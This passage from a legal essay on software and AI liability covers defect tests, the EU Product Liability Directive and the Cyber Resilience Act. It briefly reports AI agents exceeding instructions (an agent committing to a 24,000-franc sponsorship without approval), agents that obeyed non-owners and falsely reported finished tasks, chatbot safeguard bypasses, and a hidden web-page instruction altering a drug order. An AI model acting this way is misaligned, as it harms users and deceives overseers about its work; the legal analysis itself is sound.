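For other losses, the traditional reply is that customers can hire someone to read the code, much as a car owner goes to a mechanic, and a few expert readers can warn everyone else. That was expensive in 2011, but AI has since made it much cheaper, at least for security flaws. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic also used its Mythos Preview model to find several important vulnerabilities in FFmpeg,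 a widely used video program, for roughly $10,000. The accounting firm wouldn't spend that on a $1,200 program, but an airline might, and one scan can serve every customer who runs the same version.

The results vary widely between projects. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains radare2, a program of more than a million lines, writes that Anthropic's scanner sent 372 reports and that none looked like a false alarm. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), written with David Lie, predicts that AI models of this kind will do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and bespoke financial software, which resemble their training data less. A scan for security holes may also miss a wrong tax rate, because spotting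 the error requires knowing the right rate.

Repair is much slower than discovery. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software had found 37,966 candidate flaws by early November 2026. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 5,276 confirmed and distinct flaws in Anthropic's public register, of which 217 were listed as fixed. The 372 reports about Radare2 went to one person who maintains it as a hobby.

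AI also weakens the premise that customers can't inspect closed code. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can take a closed program, reconstruct plausible source code for it, and use that to find vulnerabilities. A customer with a copy of the program could therefore learn something about its safety without the vendor's help. This would not work for a hosted service, where the customer has no copy, and finding a flaw would not give the customer a right to repair it.

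All this makes clause 1 more practical than it was in 2011, but it strengthens the case for liability more than the case for the exemption. The vendor can run the same scan, knows what the code is supposed to do, and can send everyone one fix. As inspection gets cheaper, a vendor has less excuse for releasing a program without inspecting it.

### Harm from attackers

Several commenters thought it unfair to blame vendors for other people's crimes. One asked whether people should sue the carmaker every time someone forces a lock. Another, Jurgen Voorneveld, distinguished safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from attackers). He wrote that a manufacturer can make a lock that doesn't explode in your hand, but not one that withstands a man with a sledgehammer.

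Anderson illustrates the problem with a large program that has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester about a billion hours to find on average. Paddy, an attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, a defender, tests for 10 million hours a year and finds about 10,000, but the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from its inputs.) A vendor could therefore spend enormous sums on testing and still miss the bug that a part-time attacker finds.

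This is a good argument against making vendors pay for every successful attack, which clause 2 nearly does, but it is weaker against shared liability. Schneier replies that courts already divide responsibility for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and others, while today the network owner bears the whole cost of an attack. A vendor can't stop a user from sticking a password on the monitor, as one of his readers observed, but it can avoid storing passwords in plain text. The objection also doesn't apply to Mortenson's bid, Hou-Tex's dry hole or the CrowdStrike outage, because none of them involved an attack.

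In a 2008 comment, Shachar Shemesh suggested making each party's liability proportional to how exclusively it can fix the bug. The vendor would pay most when only it can fix the bug, and users would bear part of the loss when they can fix it too, as with the open-source Apache web server. Like Kamp and Geer's proposal, this rule ties liability to control, but it avoids their all-or-nothing choice between a refund and full damages.

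### Are open weights like open source?

Developers of hosted chatbots would fall under clause 2 because their customers receive no copy of the model. OpenAI could no longer rely on the liability cap in its terms of use. A June 2026 essay on Schneier's blog similarly argues that companies should answer for what their AI agents say as they would for human employees, even if some AI lawyers and doctors then become unprofitable.

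Open-weight models are harder to classify as open or closed. Anyone can download and run them, and usually modify them, but people can't read their weights the way they read source code. A programmer who knows the tax rules can find the line of code that applies the wrong rate, but nobody can find a large model's bad medical advice by reading the billions of numbers set during its training.

A reader quoted in LWN's *Comments on "Linux guru argues against security liability (ZDNet UK)"* proposes a test from the GPL, a common open-source licence, which defines source code as the preferred form for editing a program. Model weights partly meet this definition, because developers routinely adapt a model by training its published weights further. But to correct a mistake in the original training, they would want the training data and code, which many open-weight releases leave out. Clause 1 also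 requires source that the customer can build. For a large model, that would mean repeating the training, which few customers could afford even if they had the data.

The right to disable parts doesn't carry over well either. A hospital can't delete the part of a model that gives dosage advice, because no separate part does that. It can train the model to refuse dosage questions, or add a filter, and then test whether that worked. With its own copy, the hospital can run thousands of test cases, add a second check on every dose, and keep the version that passed, whereas the developer of a hosted model might change it after the hospital's tests. Open weights therefore give a deployer (the business that puts the model to use) much of the control that Kamp and Geer wanted, but very little of the ability to inspect.

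Publishing source code doesn't help people who never bought the software, because Clause 1 limits the vendor's liability to a refund. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario after Google's AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Publishing the model's weights would not have protected him, just as publishing the webcams' source code would not have protected Dyn. Ordinary open-source software has the same gap, and the European Union exempts it only outside commercial activity. Open weights can also increase the danger, because people who download a model can train away its safeguards and the developer can't recall their copies.

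A comparable exemption for AI would have to require the developer to give deployers what they need to prevent harm. That would include the weights and a licence to modify them, an account of the training data, and the name of any earlier model it built on, as the counterpart of Geer's list of components. The developer would also have to publish its safety tests and results so that others could rerun the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars show why outsiders need to check. Private laboratories exposed software in the cars that recognised official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

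The most useful disclosure might be a current list of known failures. Timberline's internal memo about its bug would have helped Mortenson far more than the source code. AI developers learn about failures from red-teaming and users' complaints, and a developer that kept such findings from its deployers would lose the exemption.

Even with all this, the exemption makes sense only for claims by businesses that can test and adapt a model. A consumer who downloads one is in the same position as Ganssle's patient with the leaflet. For claims by outsiders, under Shemesh's rule, the deployer would bear most of the loss if a filter or further training could have prevented the harm, and the developer would bear most of it if only a new training run could have. But if the deployer is a small company that can't pay, an injured outsider would go uncompensated, which is a reason to keep the developer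 fully liable for bodily injury whatever it has published.

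## What counts as a defect in a program or an AI model?

Adding the word "defective" to Kamp and Geer's clause 2 would help vendors only if courts could tell a defect from an ordinary bug. Every large program contains bugs, and no vendor can test every combination of inputs and settings its customers will use. If every bug were a defect, vendors would in effect insure their customers against all malfunctions, so a liability rule has to treat only some bugs as defects.

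Short definitions of a defect don't work well, as two examples in *Software Liability* (Kaner, 1997) show. If a defect is any failure to meet the specification, a program that crashes the customer's hard disk isn't defective as long as the specification never mentioned the disk. If a defect is anything that makes the program unfit for use, a seller might have to pay for an impossibly complex screen layout the customer requested.

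### Three bugs in one pump

American courts mostly judge designs by two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The EU's new directive uses a related test based on the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the danger against the cost of a safer design, as with the pump's $20 dose check. The results depend heavily on the type of bug, as three hypothetical bugs in the infusion pump show.

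A wrong calculation is the easiest case. Suppose the pump accepts a patient's weight in pounds but treats the number as kilograms, so it delivers 2.2 times the right dose. The pump fails both tests, because nurses expect correct arithmetic and the right formula would have cost the maker almost nothing. The patient could also argue that the error is a manufacturing defect, for which liability is truly strict, because the code departs from the intended formula. However, FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software* found no computer case that a claimant had won with this argument.

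The tests are harder to apply to a memory error. Suppose the pump downloads drug names over the hospital network, sets aside space for 64 characters, and never checks that a name fits. An attacker can send a longer name, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, possibly with the attacker's own commands. Programmers have known about this error, called a buffer overflow, for decades, but nurses have no particular expectations about it. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the consumer-expectations test for cases in which users know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A court would probably apply the risk-utility test here.

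The result then depends on which alternative design the court considers. The cheapest is the same program with one more line that checks the length. Once somebody has found a bug, a repaired program is nearly always a cheap alternative, so almost every bug would be a defect and liability would effectively be strict. If the court also counts the cost of finding the bug before release, it has to examine how the vendor tested, which is a negligence inquiry. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, expects the product approach to lead to such an inquiry.

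Courts could avoid both results by accepting only alternatives that an engineer could have chosen without knowing where the bug was. For the pump, one might be a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most such overflows, or a separate chip that enforces a maximum dose. Experts can estimate what these measures cost, and each one prevents a class of failures. Adopting a memory-safe language is expensive for an old product and much cheaper for a new one, so the same overflow might be a defect in a pump designed in 2025 but not in one from 1995. More alternatives will become reasonable as formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, becomes cheaper.

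A novel vulnerability is usually not a defect under either approach. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, let attackers read secret data by exploiting the way processors guess at upcoming instructions and start them early. Processors had worked that way for about two decades. If the pump's maker had sold it with such a chip in 2015, the maker would almost certainly have won under the Third Restatement, which counts only foreseeable risks. It would have a weaker defence if it sold the same pump in 2019. As Musser points out, some bugs become vulnerabilities only when someone discovers how to exploit them, so whether the same code is defective can depend on when it was sold.

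Whatever the test, the claimant needs an expert who can explain the code. In *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems* (2012), a family claimed that faulty software caused a baby monitor's alarm to fail before their child died. Musser reports that South Carolina's highest court ruled against them because their expert evidence on the computer science was inadequate, but accepted that a better-supported design claim would be appropriate in such a case.

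### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

A legislature could settle some of these cases in advance. Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, argues that warranty, negligence and product liability all lead to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He models his answer on building codes, which specify features of the finished building rather than how the builder should work.

According to a summary in Resilient Cyber's *Software*, Dempsey would set a floor by listing flaws for which a vendor is automatically liable if someone exploits them and causes damage. Candidates include default passwords and path traversal, in which an attacker uses characters such as "../" to reach files outside the permitted folder. The list could draw on a catalogue of common weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation keeps under a government contract. For other flaws, courts would apply an ordinary defect test.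 A vendor that had followed a recognised secure development process would have a safe harbour protecting it from liability for flaws that are hard to detect.

The pump's buffer overflow would probably fall below the floor, and the safe harbour would cover a flaw like Spectre. The scheme would not cover the wrong dose calculation, because no attacker exploited it.

Jeff Williams, who helped create another well-known list of software flaws, objected that every type of vulnerability ranges "from completely obvious to insanely complex". He could imagine liability for the obvious ones, but found it hard to blame a developer for the complex ones. Robert Thau similarly argued, in a comment on Schneier's *On Software Liabilities*, that engineers may fully understand a type of flaw and still be unable to detect every instance of it.

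This is a strong objection if liability should follow blame. But a strict rule could also be meant to make vendors adopt tools that eliminate a whole type of flaw, as memory-safe languages do for most buffer overflows. For flaws without such a tool, automatic liability would mostly work as insurance. A shorter list, limited to flaws that vendors know how to rule out, would answer much of Williams's objection, although someone would have to choose which flaws to include from MITRE's catalogue, which had more than 900 entries in January 2024.

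The safe harbour has a different weakness, because a vendor can follow every step of a good process and still ship a dangerous product. This is why Dempsey doesn't base the floor on process. DFRLab cites Microsoft, which promotes secure development practices but has still had severe incidents caused by flawed design. Safe harbours are still popular. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, describes renewed hopes for a "quick-fix solution" based on standards from NIST, the US standards agency. A 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches already relies mainly on such standards. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, thinks tort liability is the wrong tool and would rather require vendors to disclose how they develop software.

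The most serious gap in nearly all current proposals is that they cover only security. Musser compares the CrowdStrike outage with NotPetya, a 2017 attack in which Russian-sponsored hackers hid malware in accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. Each caused losses of roughly $10 billion. Linkos could almost certainly have done nothing to stop such capable attackers, while CrowdStrike appears to have rushed out an untested update. Yet these proposals would expose Linkos to liability and not CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike traced its crash to a program reading past the end of a block of memory, which MITRE lists among the most dangerous software errors, but no attacker was involved. Mortenson and Hou-Tex would also recover nothing under these proposals.

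Musser also expects such a rule to make vendors rush out patches for low-risk vulnerabilities, even if the patches introduced bugs that harmed customers directly. He would apply a malpractice standard to all bugs but limit the right to sue mainly to people who have a contract with the vendor or something close to one. That would help Mortenson, but not the passengers whose flights Delta cancelled.

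### Judging the code or judging the crash

Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky would apply product liability to software security more directly. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), which summarises their article, they consider product liability a better basis for a federal law than negligence. A court would examine the code and ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have removed the flaw. They also want Congress to define software as a product and make liability waivers unenforceable.

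Negligence is harder for the claimant to prove, but it is more flexible. Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* explains that it can require a company to search for unknown risks, or let the company leave a known risk in place if it warns users. DFRLab reviewed 123 writings on software liability, going back to 1967, and found little sign of agreement on which approach is better. The choice matters less than such a long debate suggests, because the outcome under the defect model still depends on which alternatives a court accepts.

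Bryan Choi's proposal in *Crashworthy Code* (2019) avoids part of the hindsight problem. It starts from the premise that some code crashes are statistically inevitable. Courts already hold carmakers responsible for injuries that a more crashworthy car would have prevented, even if the car did not cause the collision. Choi would similarly require makers of software-controlled machines to limit the harm when their code fails. According to Jotwell, a court would check whether the software used reasonable fault-tolerance techniques, which contain an error between its onset and the end of the crash.

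Fault tolerance for the pump might mean a timer that stops the motor if the main program freezes. In the Golden Spread case, it might have meant a lubricant pump that kept running until the turbine stopped, regardless of the new software's commands. An engineer can plan both safeguards without knowing which line of code will fail.

The proposal suits machines that have a safe state to fall back on. Some don't. For example, a pump that stops delivering a vital drug can also kill. The proposal is also less useful for programs that keep running and give wrong answers. Timberline's program displayed 19 error messages, so a crashworthy version might have refused to produce a total. But Hou-Tex's mapping software gave no sign of trouble, which is also a typical failure of AI models.

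### When the output varies

A chatbot chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer the same dosage question correctly 98 times out of 100. If each wrong answer is a defect, like one cracked bottle from a good production line, the developer is liable for every error. If the defect must be in the design, the claimant has to show that another design would have made fewer errors.

Proving causation then depends on how much an alternative design would reduce the error rate. If it would cut wrong answers from 2% to 0.5%, it would prevent three in four errors, so it would more likely than not have prevented the one that hurt the claimant. If it would cut them only to 1.2%, it would prevent two in five, and the claimant would lose under the usual standard of proof, even though the change might save many other people.

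Rare failures take a lot of testing to measure. To be 95% confident that a model errs on fewer than one in 10,000 questions of some type, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without an error. The tester also needs the version of the model that gave the harmful answer, which the developer of a hosted model may have replaced.

Since no line of code is at fault, the claimant has to propose a change to the training or to the system around the model. Retraining is a risky proposal because it can make other answers worse. For example, a model might give 20 dangerous answers per 10,000 questions about one drug and 10 per 10,000 about another. Retraining might cut the first number to 2 but raise the second to 40. Under the Third Restatement, an alternative doesn't count if it introduces equal or greater dangers elsewhere, so a patient harmed by advice on the first drug could not rely on this retraining.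 A filter or an external check is easier to defend because it leaves the model's other answers mostly unchanged.

Fine-tuning, in which a deployer trains the model further on its own examples, makes it harder to tell whose product failed. Even harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. The best evidence comes from testing the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions. If only the fine-tuned model fails, the deployer is the more obvious defendant, unless the developer sold the fine-tuning service and knew that fine-tuning could cause such a failure.

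### A false medical answer

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot for a child's dose and gets a number ten times too high. The claimant could propose a safer design that looks up the dose in a drug reference, links to the entry, and blocks any number outside the listed range. To show that this design would have been safer, the claimant would need the saved conversation, the model version and settings, repeated runs with and without the lookup, and the results of the developer's and hospital's own tests.

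Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a similar failure in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao argues that a developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation if its interface presented invented decisions as retrieved authorities. If the interface labelled them as unverified and told the lawyers to check a legal database, the lawyers would bear most of the fault. The same reasoning applies to clinicians who receive adequate information about a system's sources, uncertainty and limits.

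Negligent misrepresentation requires a lack of reasonable care, so this part of Yao's scheme is not strict liability. It also works better for professionals than for a parent who asks a chatbot at home and can't judge the answer. Yao would have developers display confidence estimates, but those help only if they match how often the answers are correct, and a wrong dose marked "95% confident" would be worse than one with no estimate.

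### A bypassed safeguard

People can get past an AI system's safeguards without breaking into anything. Musser gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because a few pieces of tape made it read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". This failure is easily called a bug, but it may not be a vulnerability, because the tape did not bypass a formal security barrier. A law limited to vulnerabilities, like Dempsey's, might therefore not cover a chatbot that a user persuades to give instructions for making a poison.

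For the chatbot, the alternative design could be a separate model that screens requests and answers. The claimant would need to show how often the trick worked with and without the screen, and whether the developer knew about the trick from red-teaming or public reports. The developer would respond by showing how many legitimate questions from doctors or chemistry students the screen would have blocked.

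The attacker's crime is another obstacle to liability. *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* lists it among the reasons for doubting claims over hacked devices, since a third party's wrongdoing is usually the immediate cause of the damage. But courts sometimes require people to guard against foreseeable crimes, as landlords must for their tenants. AI developers would struggle to argue that attempts to bypass safeguards are unforeseeable, since they pay people to try it. Even so, a stranger poisoned by a user who bypassed a safeguard would have a much better claim than a user who bypassed it and then hurt himself.

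With AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, the attacker may be someone other than the user. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and control of their own virtual machines. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or fell for impersonation, though others refused to fake emails or resisted manipulation. An obvious alternative design would check a verified account instead of a displayed name. But whoever set up the agents had also given them unrestricted command access and set no limits on their tools, and a court might blame that choice more than the model.

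### An agent that exceeds its instructions

In a case Yao takes from the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

The alternative design here is a spending cap, or a rule that the agent must describe any major commitment and wait for approval. A claimant can show that approval steps are feasible, because the coding agents Claude Code and Codex already use them for actions such as running commands. Yao would extend them to actions that are irreversible, affect outsiders, or have serious financial or legal consequences. A court would also have to weigh the drawbacks, because each approval step slows the agent and users who see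 too many requests may stop reading them.

The main evidence is the log of instructions, messages, tool use and approvals. The agent's own account is not enough, because Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished, including one that said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Yao would require tamper-evident logs and, if records were missing, let a court draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging.

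Heyneman lost only money, so a tort claim would run into the economic loss rule and probably the developer's terms of use. Better proof of a defect would not remove either obstacle.

### Who pays which share?

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence on its own. Courts still have to divide fault among the people and companies involved.

Yao proposes examining the harmful step in the log. A court would check whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals and actions connects that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take that step, and whether it took a high-risk action without confirmation. The Davos sponsorship was connected to Heyneman's goal, so Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may be liable for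 leaving out spending limits. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay, he would bear part of the loss.

Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a design defect when nothing connects the step to the user's goal, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm. By analogy, an employer is not responsible for an employee who abandons the job for private purposes. This explains why the user shouldn't be liable, but it doesn't justify holding the developer liable. The developer's liability still depends on showing that another design would have detected the drift, which is the alternative-design test again.

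*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes mapping how developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users each contributed to the harm, and treating the system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care they took. Such a map is useful because "the developer" is often several parties. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot supplied the models, an open-source project called OpenClaw connected them to email and other tools, and the owners set the permissions. Under the defect tests, each party would be responsible for the alternatives within its control: the model supplier for resistance to manipulation, OpenClaw for identity checks, and the owner for command access.

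Attackers complicate the division of liability because they rarely pay. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes a hospital's AI agent change a drug order, and the patient's injury costs $1 million. A jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 40% to an attacker nobody can find. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient collects $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from either the developer or the hospital, so the developer could end up paying all of it despite having only 30% of the fault.

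## What does the EU's new liability law for software require?

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the maker of a defective product will owe the victim just as much if a criminal exploited a flaw in it. If nobody can find the attacker, the maker will pay the attacker's share of the damages as well as its own. The patient whose drug order an attacker changed could collect the full $1 million from the AI agent's developer, provided the agent was defective.

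The Directive replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. A directive binds governments, so each of the 27 member states must write the rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 law continues to govern older ones. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left out products launched on the 9th, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.

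### Software is a product, information is not

The Directive covers operating systems, apps and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. It treats AI developers as manufacturers, so OpenAI and Google could not argue in a European court, as they do in American ones, that a chatbot is not a product. It also covers free apps if a business supplies them commercially.

Information is not a product, however, and the preamble gives e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had already made this distinction in *VI v KRONE – Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

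A chatbot's wrong answer could fall on either side of that line. The developer will probably compare it to the newspaper column. The user will reply that the software worked out the answer for them, and that software is unsafe if it produces dangerous answers. The user seems to have the better argument, because the preamble makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a product designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". Courts have not yet decided this.

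### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only individuals have a right to compensation. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim, and an organisation can sue on behalf of a group, but a company can't claim for its own losses.

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work. Compensation includes financial losses resulting from these harms, such as lost earnings after an injury. Payment for pain and suffering depends on national law.

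The rules for property and data differ. If a faulty program destroys a laptop used for both work and private life, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for files used partly for work, which legislators excluded because they feared too many lawsuits. The owner also can't claim for files that can be restored free of charge from a backup, or for the defective product itself. Privacy law covers data leaks.

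Purely financial loss does not qualify, so most of the business disputes described earlier would fail under the Directive. The accounting firm with the tax penalty, Mortenson and Delta are all companies, and they lost only money. Delta's stranded passengers are people, but a missed flight is neither an injury nor damage to property. According to its preamble, the Directive is meant to protect natural persons and leaves other claims to contract law and national tort law. Licence terms therefore matter about as much as before for a vendor of payroll or logistics software. The Directive puts new pressure mainly on vendors whose software can injure people, break their belongings or wipe their private files.

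### A faulty update to a running app

Suppose a company launches a running app in March 2027. It costs €60 a year and uses an AI model, bought from a supplier, to coach users through their earphones. In October an update installs a retrained model that estimates effort mainly from heart rate. Beta blockers, a common group of heart medicines, keep the heart rate low, so the new model underestimates the effort of runners who take them. The app tells an exhausted 58-year-old user, who had entered his beta blocker in the app, to speed up. He collapses, breaking his wrist and his phone. The update also deletes two years of his training records.

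His treatment costs €4,000, he loses €3,000 in earnings, a new phone costs €600, and a technician charges €200 to recover the records. He can claim all €7,800, though if his health insurer paid for the treatment, the insurer can claim that part. He can't claim the €60 subscription. If he were a running coach who used the records for work, he couldn't claim the €200 either. Another user who got bad advice, stayed healthy and wasted €100 on a race entry would get nothing.

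**Defect.** Under the Directive, the app is defective if it did not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, whether the product can keep learning, and mandatory safety rules. Unlike a claimant in many American states, the runner does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design. He can argue that an app that asks about heart medicine should take the answer into account. A line in the terms telling users to consult a doctor would not make an otherwise defective app safe.

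The company will probably release a corrected model soon afterwards. A court cannot find the October version defective solely because a better one followed. This rule partly addresses the hindsight problem, in which every repaired bug looks like proof that a cheap alternative existed, and it lets a vendor fix a bug without conceding that the product was defective.

**Evidence.** The runner has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, perhaps a recording of the coaching, a medical report and complaints from other users, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for the old and new models, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. This is a large change in countries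 where claimants normally see few of their opponent's documents. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure rule goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The court presumes that the app was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it malfunctioned as obviously as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Once the runner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

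Another presumption matters more for AI. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure because of technical complexity, the runner only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, without explaining how the model works. If an expert fed the runner's data from that day into both versions, and got advice to slow down from the old model but to speed up from the new one, that would probably be enough unless the company could rebut the presumption. The presumption helps most in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of certainty, and may add little where a claimant only ever has to show that something is more likely than not.

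**Updates.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates. The company therefore can't defend itself by showing that the March version was sound. American law deals poorly with a vendor like Landmark because liability depends mainly on the product's condition at the time of sale. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't has to pay for the resulting injuries. If it sent the update and the user carelessly ignored it, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

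The company also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. Textbooks describe the effect of beta blockers on heart rate, so the defence would fail here.

This defence depends on whether anyone *could* have discovered the defect, and its wording doesn't mention what the search would have cost. A court deciding a negligence claim would ask whether trials with users on heart medicine were worth paying for. Read literally, the Directive makes the company liable even if they weren't. Enough tests could also, in principle, reveal an error that an AI model makes on one question in a million. If courts read the defence this way, liability for rare model errors that make a product unsafe will be close to truly strict. They might instead soften it when they decide how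 much safety the public can expect from such a product.

The test for the defence also covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A company that can still send updates would probably lose the defence once researchers had published the flaw, as they did with Spectre in 2018.

The runner can sue the app company. He can also sue the model's supplier if the model was defective, and recover the full damages from either company. The supplier is not liable if it proves the fault lay in the app's design, for example because the app never passed on the information about medicines. If the app company is outside the EU, he can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. None of them can rely on a liability cap in the terms of use, and member states may not cap liability either. The app company and the supplier can still agree by contract which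 of them ultimately bears the cost.

A claimant has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

If the app had first gone on sale in 2025, the old law would normally apply. But the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Where no specific safety rule sets the threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also raises the risk or creates a new hazard. Replacing the AI model in an old app could therefore bring the app under the new rules.

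### Who pays for open-source code?

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program in a public repository owes nothing if it fails, and the same usually goes for a non-profit organisation. The exemption ends when the supplier charges a price, or takes users' personal data for anything other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Under the Kamp–Geer proposal, by contrast, any vendor could limit its liability by handing over the source code.

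If the running app reads the heart-rate sensor with a volunteer's open-source library, and a bug in that library causes the runner's collapse, the app company is liable for the whole loss and the volunteer is not. The company therefore has a reason to test the free code it uses, or to pay someone to maintain it.

Small commercial suppliers get weaker protection. A company that builds their software into its product can agree not to recover its payments from them, but the injured person can still sue them directly. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) notes that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considers it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

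It is unclear which open-weight AI models the exemption covers. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and pass on. A model may not fit that description if its training code is secret or its licence forbids certain uses. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services may also be acting commercially. A university group that publishes a model for research has a much stronger claim to the exemption.

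### Duties before anyone is hurt

The Directive applies only after an injury. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets requirements that manufacturers must meet beforehand, and regulators can fine them for violations even if nobody has been harmed. The Act covers only the cybersecurity of hardware and software, such as baby monitors, smartwatches and apps. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and most cloud services that aren't part of a covered product.

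Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or of a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report, which is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month for an incident.

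The Act's main design requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list the software components, and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

The Act would not have helped the runner, because no attacker was involved and the Act sets no requirements for ordinary malfunctions like the faulty coaching. If someone had broken into the app and altered his heart-rate data, the company's reports under the Act would show when it learned of the security flaw. Timberline kept that sort of record to itself. From the end of 2027, a court could also presume a defect under the Directive if a product breached the Act's safety requirements. The two laws therefore complement each other fairly well on security.

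### Which countries are ready?

By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws as of late summer 2026. Twelve other states had drafts, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, later scheduled the final vote on its bill for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the bill had passed. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

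If a member state is late in passing a law to implement the Directive, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company until that law is passed. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay, but neither is as good as a direct claim against the company.

National laws will differ somewhat, although the Directive forbids stricter or more lenient rules except where it allows them. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while nine other states, including Germany and the Netherlands, have chosen to keep it. Denmark would let courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, whereas Finland would limit disclosure to evidence that already exists. Reed Smith notes that Finland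 and Sweden describe the difficulty of proof in milder terms than the Directive does, which might make the presumption for complex cases easier to use there. An AI company could therefore face a somewhat harder case in Finland than in Germany over the same faulty update.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

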